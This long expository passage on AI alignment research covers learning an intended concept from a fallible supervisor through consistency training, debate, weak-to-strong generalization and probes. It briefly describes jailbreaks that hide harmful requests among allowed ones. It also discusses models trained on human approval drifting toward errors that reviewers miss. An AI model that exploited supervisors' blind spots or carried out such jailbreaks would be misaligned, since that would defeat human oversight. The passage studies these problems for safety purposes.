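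The definition assumes someone has supplied *d*. According to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Dwork and colleagues suggest it might reflect the best approximation society has agreed on. The same paper objects that the similarity of two people is essentially contested, with several competing understandings that depend on context. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that defining an agreed metric seems to require first solving a non-trivial fairness problem.

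*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the definition circular, arguing that choosing a distance presupposes knowledge of what is fair. Fleisher argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that we have to make moral judgements about which features are relevant before we can measure similarity. He concludes that individual fairness can't provide a substantive definition of fairness without circularity.

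The supervisor already has the concept of soundness and wants to get it into a system. Her checks can draw on what she knows without harm, but it does matter if they need more knowledge than she has. Circularity would be a serious flaw if she were using the checks to define soundness, because a definition is supposed to explain a concept to someone who doesn't have it.

### When an expert's opinion is evidence

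Consistency training treats a prompt as equivalent to the same prompt with a certain kind of remark added. The remark is plainly irrelevant when Irpan and colleagues add a maths expert's wrong answer to "What is 2+2?"

Now suppose a model has to decide from a written description whether a rash is condition A or condition B, and it is 60% confident in A. The prompt adds that a dermatologist who examined the patient says B. If dermatologists are right about such cases 90% of the time, and her examination is independent of the description, the probability of B is

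0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

A model that has learned to ignore the remark will still answer A, and will be right in only about 14% of such cases.

We can do the same calculation for the sum. Suppose the model is 99.9% confident in 4 rather than 5, and the maths expert is also right 90% of the time. The probability of 5 after hearing the expert is then

0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.9%

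so ignoring the expert costs almost nothing. The two remarks have the same form and come from equally reliable people. They differ in how much the model already knows, so a rule that sorts prompts by their wording alone can't treat both correctly.

Irpan and colleagues built their training data so that the user always prefers a wrong answer, which makes the user's remarks irrelevant and always safe to ignore. They took the questions from benchmarks with known answers, so wrong suggestions were easy to choose. But real users are often right, and a test with only wrong suggestions can't show whether a model has also learned to ignore good ones. The professor's opinion that misled most methods on school maths has the same problem.

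The equivalence is more convincing for jailbreaks. A harmful request is still harmful if someone hides it in a long list of allowed ones. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on the model's own refusals cut the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9%. But some context changes the right response. For example, a question about lethal doses of a medicine means something different in a hospital's safety checklist. The researchers therefore also tested the models on harmless prompts that look harmful. The version of the training that matches activations was less effective against jailbreaks but rarely made a model refuse more of the harmless prompts.

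Irpan and colleagues point out that a fixed set of written responses goes out of date when developers change their minds about what a model should refuse or what tone it should take. With their consistency training, a change in how the model responds to plain prompts carries over to the wrapped ones. This bears on the circularity argument because it shows that someone can know which prompts belong together while the correct response to them is still undecided.

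### Equivalences that a supervisor can see

Some equivalences seem to follow from logic alone. For example, "If whales are fish, they have gills" and its contrapositive, "If whales don't have gills, they aren't fish", have the same truth value whatever the supervisor has in mind.

This is right as long as she is asking about truth. If she wanted to know which statements a young child would understand, the contrapositive might well need a different answer. So she has to know that her concept depends on what a statement means and not on how it is worded, which is easy to know for factual questions.

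But logical equivalences exclude little. The sailor who thinks whales are fish accepts both conditionals. None of the eight types of essay is logically equivalent to another, so logic alone leaves all 256 marking rules possible.

A better reply to the circularity argument is that people can often see that two questions have the same answer without knowing what it is. Few people can work out 3,847 × 296 in their heads, but anyone who understands multiplication can see that 296 × 3,847 is the same. The argument's conclusion is that choosing equivalences requires knowing the concept, which is a weaker requirement than knowing the answers. The supervisor misjudges polished essays, but she can say without reading any essays that she cares about arguments and not about prose.

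How many candidates this rules out depends on how much the essays differ. Suppose she has 100 essays with 100 different arguments, and a language model rewrites each one into four versions: polished or rough, and long or short. That makes 400 texts and 2⁴⁰⁰ ways of marking them. If she declares the four versions of each essay equivalent, 2¹⁰⁰ ways remain. This removes 300 bits of uncertainty and rules out "sound or polished", without her having to judge any of the arguments.

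The remaining 100 bits consist of one bit for each argument. To remove these with more equivalences, she would have to say that two essays with different arguments deserve the same mark. She can sometimes do this, for instance if both arguments have the same logical form and equally secure premises. Usually she would need to know whether each argument is sound, and then she might as well label it. This difficulty doesn't appear in the table of eight types because the table counts all sound arguments as one type from the start.

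The remaining rival concepts are properties of the argument itself, such as "reaches a popular conclusion" or "would persuade the supervisor in plain prose". The second includes every mistake she makes in judging arguments that isn't caused by polished writing.

The rewriting can also go wrong if a language model supplies a missing step while tidying up the prose, so that the polished version is sound and the rough one isn't. The check would then require the same mark for two essays that deserve different ones, and noticing this takes the skill that the supervisor lacks.

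### Learning the equivalences from people

If the supervisor can't list the equivalences, a system might learn them from her judgements about particular pairs. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes this approach, using a qualified and fair-minded "human fairness arbiter" to judge how similar people are. The method then extends these judgements to people the arbiter hasn't seen. It reduces the number of questions for the arbiter by measuring distances from a few representative people. For a thousand people, comparing everyone with one representative takes 999 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 499,500.

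If a concept sorts essays into two groups, one representative is enough, because every other essay either belongs with it or doesn't. But if everyone knows the representative is sound, asking whether another essay belongs with it amounts to asking whether that essay is sound. The supervisor would group polished but unsound essays with the representative, and the system would still learn the labeller's rule. Comparisons are more useful when they hold something fixed, as with two versions of the same argument.

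In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) tried to learn similarity metrics from people's judgements about a tool that predicts reoffending. They assume that these judgements encode the metric each person adheres to. This assumption fails for the supervisor, whose verdicts encode her mistakes as well as her standard. Fleisher raises the same worry about fairness arbiters, whose errors are sometimes systematic biases and not just noise.

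*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes a way to test a proposed metric instead of learning one. Crowdworkers look at pairs of people whom a risk assessment tool has rated at different levels of risk, and judge whether the difference is fair. Each worker sees only the features that one candidate metric uses. If a metric treats two people as similar but workers find the different treatment fair, that is evidence against the metric. This test doesn't require knowing either person's true risk. However, workers can't object to the absence of a feature they were never shown.

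People's judgements also depend on how a question is worded. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the options were described as saving 200 people for certain or a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, only 22% chose the certain option.

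Most people can see that the two descriptions are equivalent when they look at both together. This supports the consistency approach, because people who judge single cases inconsistently can still recognise that the cases should get the same answer.

However, such framing effects also influence judgements of equivalence. In a 1977 paper, Tversky reported that most people thought East and West Germany were more similar to each other than Sri Lanka and Nepal were. Most people in another group, asked which pair was more different, also chose the Germanys. He attributed this to people knowing more about the Germanys, which let them think of more similarities and more differences. A supervisor could therefore sort pairs of essays differently when asked "Are these two essays basically the same?" than when asked "Do these two essays differ in any way that matters?" She could answer both questions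 and keep only the pairs on which her answers agree, but this wouldn't catch a bias that affects both answers equally.

### From small checks to global consistency

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes consistency training in its research agenda. Its *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* asks whether a method like ICM could train away a misaligned starting point. It also asks how the method relates to belief propagation, a procedure for combining probabilities across linked variables, and whether such techniques could separate aligned solutions from misaligned ones. AISI warns that some of these methods could lead to misalignment, and would like to identify those methods in advance.

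An answer to a short problem must be consistent with the answers to its clear variants, such as its contrapositive. In general, though, the model must discover which other questions are relevant. According to AISI, nobody knows whether consistency on subsets of a fixed size is enough to make a system globally consistent.

Checking a few answers at a time can miss an inconsistency. Suppose we arrange ten essays in a circle and ask a system whether each one deserves the same mark as the next. It answers "same" nine times, but says that the tenth essay and the first deserve different marks. The ten answers can't all be right, yet any nine of them are consistent, so someone who checks nine at a time will never find the problem. Checking more answers at a time doesn't solve this, because the same problem can occur in a larger circle.

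Additional questions can solve this. Suppose the system must also answer whether each essay deserves the same mark as the first. It has already answered "same" for the second essay and "different" for the tenth, so its answer must change between two neighbouring essays somewhere along the way. But it has also answered that those two neighbours deserve the same mark. These three answers contradict each other, so checking answers three at a time is enough. Similarly, if a system ranks essays by comparing every pair, any circle of preferences includes a circle of three.

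Small checks can therefore be enough if someone asks the right linking questions. These are easy to list for ten essays, but nobody has such a list for a question like whether a set of experiments shows that an AI system is safe. AISI suggests that ideas from active learning, in which a system chooses which examples to learn from, and from adversarial games might help to find them. Success would establish that a system's answers are consistent everywhere, but not that the equivalences were right. The editor's essays could still get the wrong marks after passing every check based on the other supervisor's sorting.

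## Error: separating the supervisor's mistakes from the supervisor's meaning

The supervisor's labels reflect both what she means and her mistakes. Consistency checks can expose a mistake, but they don't depend on what she means. Because labels and checks fail in different ways, using both might work better than using either alone.

### Three labels that cannot all be right

Suppose the supervisor labels three statements about one essay.

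| Statement | Her label |
|---|---|
| The third step assumes the conclusion | true |
| If the third step assumes the conclusion, the argument is unsound | true |
| The argument is unsound | false |

These labels have the form "*p*", "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*", so at least one of them is wrong. The statements can be labeled consistently in four ways. Three of these change just one of her labels, a different one each time, and the fourth changes two. Coherence gives no reason to prefer one of the first three over the other two.

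Knowing how reliable she is would help. Suppose she is wrong 5% of the time on statements like the first, 1% on statements like the second and 25% on overall verdicts like the third. If her errors are independent and the four possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that only the verdict is wrong is about 81%, compared with 13% for only the first label and 2% for only the second. But estimating those error rates requires correct answers to compare her labels with.

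Deciding which label is a mistake also requires a view of what she meant by "sound". Logic textbooks call an argument sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. An argument that assumes its conclusion can meet this standard, because every claim follows from itself. By that definition, her second label is wrong. If she meant something closer to "gives a neutral reader a reason to believe the conclusion", the second label is right and the mistake is in one of the others. We can't identify the mistake until we know what she meant, which is what we wanted to learn from the labels.

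### What someone would say and what she means

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke asks what makes it true that a person means one thing by a word and not another. He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Her past answers fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.

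Kripke argues that what she would say can't determine what she means, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. On the view he rejects, she means addition by "+" because she would answer 125, not 5, if asked for 68 + 57. But suppose she reliably forgets to carry, so that she would answer 115. The view then implies that her "+" stands for carry-free addition and that 115 is correct. Every disposition would be right by definition, so nobody could be disposed to make mistakes.

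The labeller's rule describes the supervisor's dispositions in the same way. If those dispositions determine what "good" means, the intended concept is "sound or polished", and she has never marked an essay wrongly.

One reply is that meaning depends on what a person would say under ideal conditions, with plenty of time, full attention and a good memory. But those conditions are hard to specify. If we define them as the conditions under which she gives the correct sum, we have already assumed that she means addition. If we describe them without that assumption, for example by supposing that she has a much larger brain, we have no guarantee that she would give the sum. Kripke points out that we have little idea what such a person would do.

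Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, answered that physicists rely on the ideal gas law without knowing everything that would happen if real gases were ideal. That seems a fair reply to the worry about enlarged brains, but physicists can describe an ideal gas without first deciding which measurements are errors. It is less clear that we can describe an ideal essay marker without first deciding which marks are errors.

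Developers can improve a supervisor's conditions without making them ideal, for example by giving her more time, an AI critic or a version of the essay in plain prose. All of these would probably help someone who cares about soundness. But the plain version would remove part of what the editor needs to judge, since for her a publishable essay must also be well written. So even a modest improvement in conditions relies on some view of what counts as a distraction.

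### Preferences, biases and simplicity

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a related result about inferring what people want from what they do. It models a person as a reward function *R*, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes any biases she has. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = *p*(*R*), and tries to recover *R*.

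Here are four ways to explain the supervisor's marks.

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To approve sound arguments | She judges well, except that polish misleads her |
| To approve essays that are sound or polished | She always does what she wants |
| To reject essays that are sound or polished | She always does the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She marks this way whatever she wants |

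All four predict every mark she will give, so more marks can't distinguish between them. This holds in general because, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. They argue that no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because a short extra program can compute the behaviour from any explanation. The explanations in the last three rows each add very little to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as any can be. The explanation in the first row must also specify which marks are mistakes, so its program is probably longer.

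"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" also shows that reversing both the planner and the reward function gives an explanation of the same behaviour that is similarly complex but attributes the opposite preferences. CCS has a similar ambiguity, but one bit of information from correct labels resolves it. The supervisor's labels can't resolve the ambiguity here, because both explanations predict them.

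An observer therefore needs assumptions about her preferences or biases that don't follow from observing her, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. One such assumption is coherence, that her intended verdicts never contradict each other. If we assume this, some of her marks must be mistakes, but as with the three labels above, we still don't know which.

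The argument depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, so they restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. This leaves some hope for using a pretrained model as the measure of simplicity. Its training text is full of people correcting each other and explaining what they really meant, so "wants soundness but is swayed by polish" may have a short description under the model. That would be a learned assumption about human error, and it would include whatever errors people rarely notice.

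### Assuming that errors are rare

Even if we can't say where the supervisor's mistakes are, we might assume there are few of them. Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI examined this assumption in a 2025 post about debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones.

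His protocol builds this assumption into the debate. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues against her. Bob may overrule the human's answers to no more than a share ε of all questions. If both have unlimited ability, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives every set of errors of that size, so she can't rely on a few human judgements that might all be wrong.

Irving points out that a supervisor's error rate depends on which questions she is asked. Suppose 1% of the arguments people ordinarily read are polished but unsound, and a supervisor gets exactly those wrong. Her error rate is 1% on ordinary arguments, but it could rise to 90% if a debater learns to raise mainly polished, unsound ones. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, argue in their paper that training on human approval pushes errors towards the cases reviewers miss.

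Even with a fixed set of questions, Bob can overrule a small share of answers overall but a large share on one topic. A comment on the post gives the example of an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. The programs relevant to a particular dispute are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could overrule every answer relevant to that dispute and stay within his limit.

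Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment, since many of the questions we want humans to answer have no correct answers to compare theirs with. One reply was to spend more on some questions, such as by using larger teams of experts, and see how often the better answers differ from the original ones. Suppose a panel reviews 300 random verdicts and finds no mistakes. If the panel is always right, we can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. But if polish misleads the panel too, it could find no mistakes even when a quarter of the verdicts are wrong.

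The other reply was to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it a little. This "isn't amazing", according to the reply itself. The resulting ε depends on when the debates stop being useful, so it may be higher or lower than the supervisor's errors require.

### What a few reliable labels can do

The essay example shows what an error bound would add if we had one. There are 256 possible marking rules for the eight types of essay. Suppose the types are equally common and we know that at most a quarter of the supervisor's verdicts are wrong.

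| What we use | Rules left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 |
| The padding check | 16 |
| Her labels and the error bound | 37 |
| All of these | 5 |

Labels and consistency do work better together here. These are the five rules that remain:

| Rule | Sound, polished | Sound, rough | Unsound, polished | Unsound, rough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound or polished | good | good | good | not good |
| Sound | good | good | not good | not good |
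| Polished | good | not good | good | not good |
| Everything | good | good | good | good |
| Sound or polished, not both | not good | good | good | not good |

One reliable label can be enough to identify the intended concept. If we know that a polished but unsound essay is not good, only "sound" remains. But the supervisor gets that kind of essay wrong. Reliable labels for the other three kinds rule out the last three rows but leave the earlier tie between "sound" and "sound or polished".

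In general, the number of labels we need depends on how the candidates disagree. If each question splits the remaining candidates in half, three labels are enough to pick one of eight, and ten are enough to pick one of 1,024. This is why Burns thought even ten bits of uncertainty would be manageable. In the worst case, each question separates only one candidate from the rest, so it takes seven labels to pick one of eight and 1,023 to pick one of 1,024.

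Choosing questions carefully also reduces the number of labels needed. If two candidates disagree on one question in a thousand, someone who labels randomly chosen questions will need about a thousand labels, on average, to reach one that separates them. A system that can compute both candidates' answers can find such a question without any labels, but the supervisor still has to answer it correctly.

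The supervisor can sometimes create a reliable label in an area where her judgement is poor. For example, she could take an argument that logicians have checked, break one of its steps, and have a language model polish the prose. She would know the result is unsound because she broke the step herself. This example would separate "sound" from "sound or polished", but it wouldn't separate "sound" from "free of the kinds of flaw the supervisor can think of", because every flaw she inserts is one she thought of.

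### Weak supervisors and strong students

Researchers can study unreliable supervision by using a small model as the supervisor, since they then have correct answers to compare its labels with. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained much larger models on those imperfect labels. The hope was that the larger model, the student, would work out what the task was and do it better than its supervisor. Their main measure is

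performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest.

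| Task | Ordinary training on weak labels | With changes to the training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, smallest supervisor and largest student | About 25% | Nearly 80% with a confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Better when models of intermediate size passed on the labels |
| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | Roughly 10% | 30–40% with extra training on the responses and stopping at the best moment |

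The students almost always beat their supervisors, which is encouraging because the training rewarded them for copying every label. The setup in the third row is the closest to how developers train assistants, and it has the weakest results. The improved figure in that row also depends on correct labels, which the researchers needed to find the best point to stop training.

The confidence loss combines the supervisor's labels with the student's own opinion. The training target for each example is

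(1 − *α*) × supervisor's probability + *α* × student's verdict

where the student's verdict is 1 or 0 depending on whether its probability is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that half of each batch counts as 1. They raised *α* from 0 to 0.75 early in training for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives a polished but unsound essay a probability of 0.8 of being good, and the student gives it 0.3. With *α* at 0, the target is 0.8 and training pulls the student towards the mistake. With *α* at 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training makes the student more confident in its disagreement.

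This works when the student's initial prediction is better than the supervisor's label, as it often was on standard language tasks. It would also strengthen a wrong one. The threshold also assumes that half of the examples are positive. This was true of the language tasks because the researchers had balanced them. Balancing requires correct labels or a good estimate of the proportion.

Burns and colleagues also tried adding a consistency constraint to the labels. They had the student rephrase each input and penalised it for answering the two versions differently. This didn't improve performance on the language tasks they selected. The test was preliminary and involved little tuning, but it is one of the few that directly examine whether an invariance check helps a model avoid learning a supervisor's errors. AISI concludes more broadly from the paper that consistency methods often fail to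 give reward models a useful signal. The rephrasing test supports this only indirectly, since it didn't involve reward models.

### When the errors are easy to copy

Part of the students' success may come from the kind of mistakes that small models make. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. A language model is more likely to have learned how people go wrong than how a much weaker model does, because people wrote its training data. Burns and colleagues accept that this difference may make their results too optimistic.

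A test of this concern used probes on science questions. The student could use all the numbers in a model's activations, while each supervisor could use only some of them, so the student was able to copy its supervisor exactly.

| Errors in the labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own mistakes, which the student can copy | Little better than the supervisor |
| Random mistakes at the same rate | Much better than the supervisor |
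| Copyable mistakes with random ones added | About as good as the supervisor without the random ones |

In the last row, training removed the random errors and kept the patterned ones, as we would expect from biased labels.

An even simpler test added the supervisor's verdict to each prompt, followed by "What do you think?", so the student could copy the supervisor by reading its answer. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, since a real supervisor's verdict wouldn't normally appear in the prompt. But a model that predicts people well could work out most of a human supervisor's verdicts for itself.

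Burns and colleagues also trained models on correct labels for only the easier chess puzzles, using various difficulty cutoffs, and tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher. The training improved average performance across all puzzles, but on the hardest ones the models did about as well as they had without it, or slightly worse. Because the labels were correct, bias in them can't explain this result. But on several language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well.

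### Follow-ups on weak supervision

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, gives bounds on how well a student can do. It traces the main limits to the quality of the supervisor and the training objective, and notes that too much training makes the student fit the supervisor's errors. It also proves, under certain assumptions, that a student can beat its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. Those assumptions are important because a student can also disagree with its supervisor by making new errors.

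*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extends the approach to multi-step tasks, such as online shopping. Strong models learned from a weak model's attempts, including failed ones, and recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance.

For reward models, it matters more whether a student's improvement carries over to new data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained students on one set of human preferences and tested them on others about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. One Qwen student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it was trained on but by only 0.52 on another. A different student, trained with the confidence loss, beat its teacher on its training dataset but scored 0.39 points below it on another.

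On unfamiliar datasets, students with ordinary training were on average 6.37 points short of the ceiling, and Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those points to the weak labels. Most of the shortfall would remain if the students had trained on each dataset's own labels. The datasets also have different annotators and instructions, so they may not mean quite the same thing by "helpful". If so, a student that transfers poorly may have learned one group's meaning correctly, and the test would count this as an error.

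### Models that err when Bob appears

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2024), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested whether probes can recover correct answers from a model that gives wrong ones. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob, then trained probes on prompts that mention Alice and tested them on prompts that mention Bob.

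In Alice's prompts, "the correct answer" and "the answer the model is about to give" are always the same, so a probe trained on labels from those prompts could have learned either.

The best probe, which used contrast pairs and correct labels, mostly tracked the correct answer. It recovered 89% of the difference in performance between Alice's prompts and Bob's, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those it had trained on. Probes on the middle layers did especially well. This is good evidence that an easy-to-find feature can be the intended one even when the labels fit another feature equally well.

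The result may not extend to human mistakes. A short period of fine-tuning added Bob's errors to an already pretrained model, whereas common human errors appear throughout a model's pretraining data. Cooney's later tests of lie detectors are also less encouraging.

### Adding easy labels to coherence

Combining unlabelled data with a few labels on easy cases should help if the unlabelled data shows which features are prominent and the labels show which kind of feature we want. Canavan and colleagues tried several versions of this idea in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, alongside the tests with distracting features.

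The simplest version trains one probe on a weighted sum of two losses. The CCS loss penalizes incoherence on the difficult, unlabelled task, and an ordinary loss penalizes errors on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

The other versions are ensembles, which add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes. Some probes point in random directions, and others point along the main directions of variation in the activations. The researchers weighted the probes in two ways.

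- **By consensus.** A probe gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise.
- **By accuracy on easy questions.** Each probe's weight depends on how well it ranks true number comparisons above false ones. A probe that does this 90% of the time gets about 20 times the weight of one that does it 60% of the time.

These methods sometimes did better than the existing ones, but none worked reliably across the tests. For example, the ensembles built from the main directions of variation did better on the political statements. Rescaling the probes to give each an equal spread of scores made the ensembles worse on the professor's opinion.

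The count of essay-marking rules may explain why easy labels helped only partly. A statement that one number is larger than another has no political leaning and doesn't include a professor's opinion. A probe that tracks correctness and a probe that tracks "correct, unless a professor disagrees" will do equally well on such statements, so accuracy on them can't be used to tell the two probes apart. Consensus weighting doesn't address this either, because if most probes respond to a distracting feature, the consensus will too.

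One could choose easy questions that include the distracting feature, such as simple sums that a professor gets wrong. This would probably help when the distraction is a professor's opinion, but it requires knowing about the distraction in advance, and the most worrying distractions are the ones nobody has noticed.

Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that developers who rely on generalization from easy tasks would have to predict how that training will carry over to hard ones, since nobody can evaluate performance on the hard tasks directly. The mixed results in these experiments suggest that developers can't yet predict this well.

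### Describing the task

A supervisor can also describe what she wants. The person who likes poems about the sun could have said so in one sentence, and ICM would then probably have labelled the poems correctly. A description can separate "sound" from "sound or polished" even if the supervisor never labels a polished but unsound essay.

Descriptions can also be a better guide than poor labels. In the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, some strong students trained by very weak supervisors did worse than the same models did with no puzzle training, when they just continued the game from the list of moves. On several language tasks, a short prompt with five correctly labelled examples made the largest models competitive with fine-tuned ones. Many of those tasks may have appeared in some form in the training data, in which case the prompt only had to identify a task the model already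 knew.

A description doesn't avoid Kripke's problem, since the system still has to interpret it. If the supervisor writes "mark the argument and ignore the prose", a model will use its own idea of a good argument, which it learned from people who are also misled by polished prose. She could add more instructions, but the model would have to interpret those too. As the political statements showed, a method may also follow a more prominent feature regardless of the prompt.

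### Looking inside the model

Two systems can give the same answers on every labelled example but compute them differently. Examining or changing a model's internals can therefore provide evidence missing from its answers.

Le and colleagues limit how much a student learns from weak labels by penalizing the average squared distance between its activations and those of the original pretrained model. For a Llama student trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, this raised its advantage over its teacher on a different dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. In one case, the student still finished 2.61 points below its teacher on new data, and changing the penalty's strength or the layer didn't fix this. The penalty should make it harder for a student to pick up errors peculiar to its supervisor, but it doesn't protect against errors that the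 pretrained model already shares with the supervisor.

Researchers could also test what a verdict depends on. They could train a probe for polish, which people can label reliably, then remove that feature from the activations and see which verdicts change. If many polished essays go from "good" to "not good", the system was probably relying on polish. The supervisor wouldn't need to know whether any of the arguments are sound, but she would need to think of testing for polish. Removing one feature can also damage others that the network stores in a similar place.

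Doing the same with the labeller's rule would remove much of the information about soundness. Although the supervisor's labels are biased as labels of soundness, they are perfectly accurate labels of what she would say, so researchers could train a probe to predict her verdicts and remove whatever it finds. But the probe would also pick up soundness, because her verdicts are right three-quarters of the time. In the essay example, they correlate with soundness at about 0.58, exactly as strongly as they do with polish.
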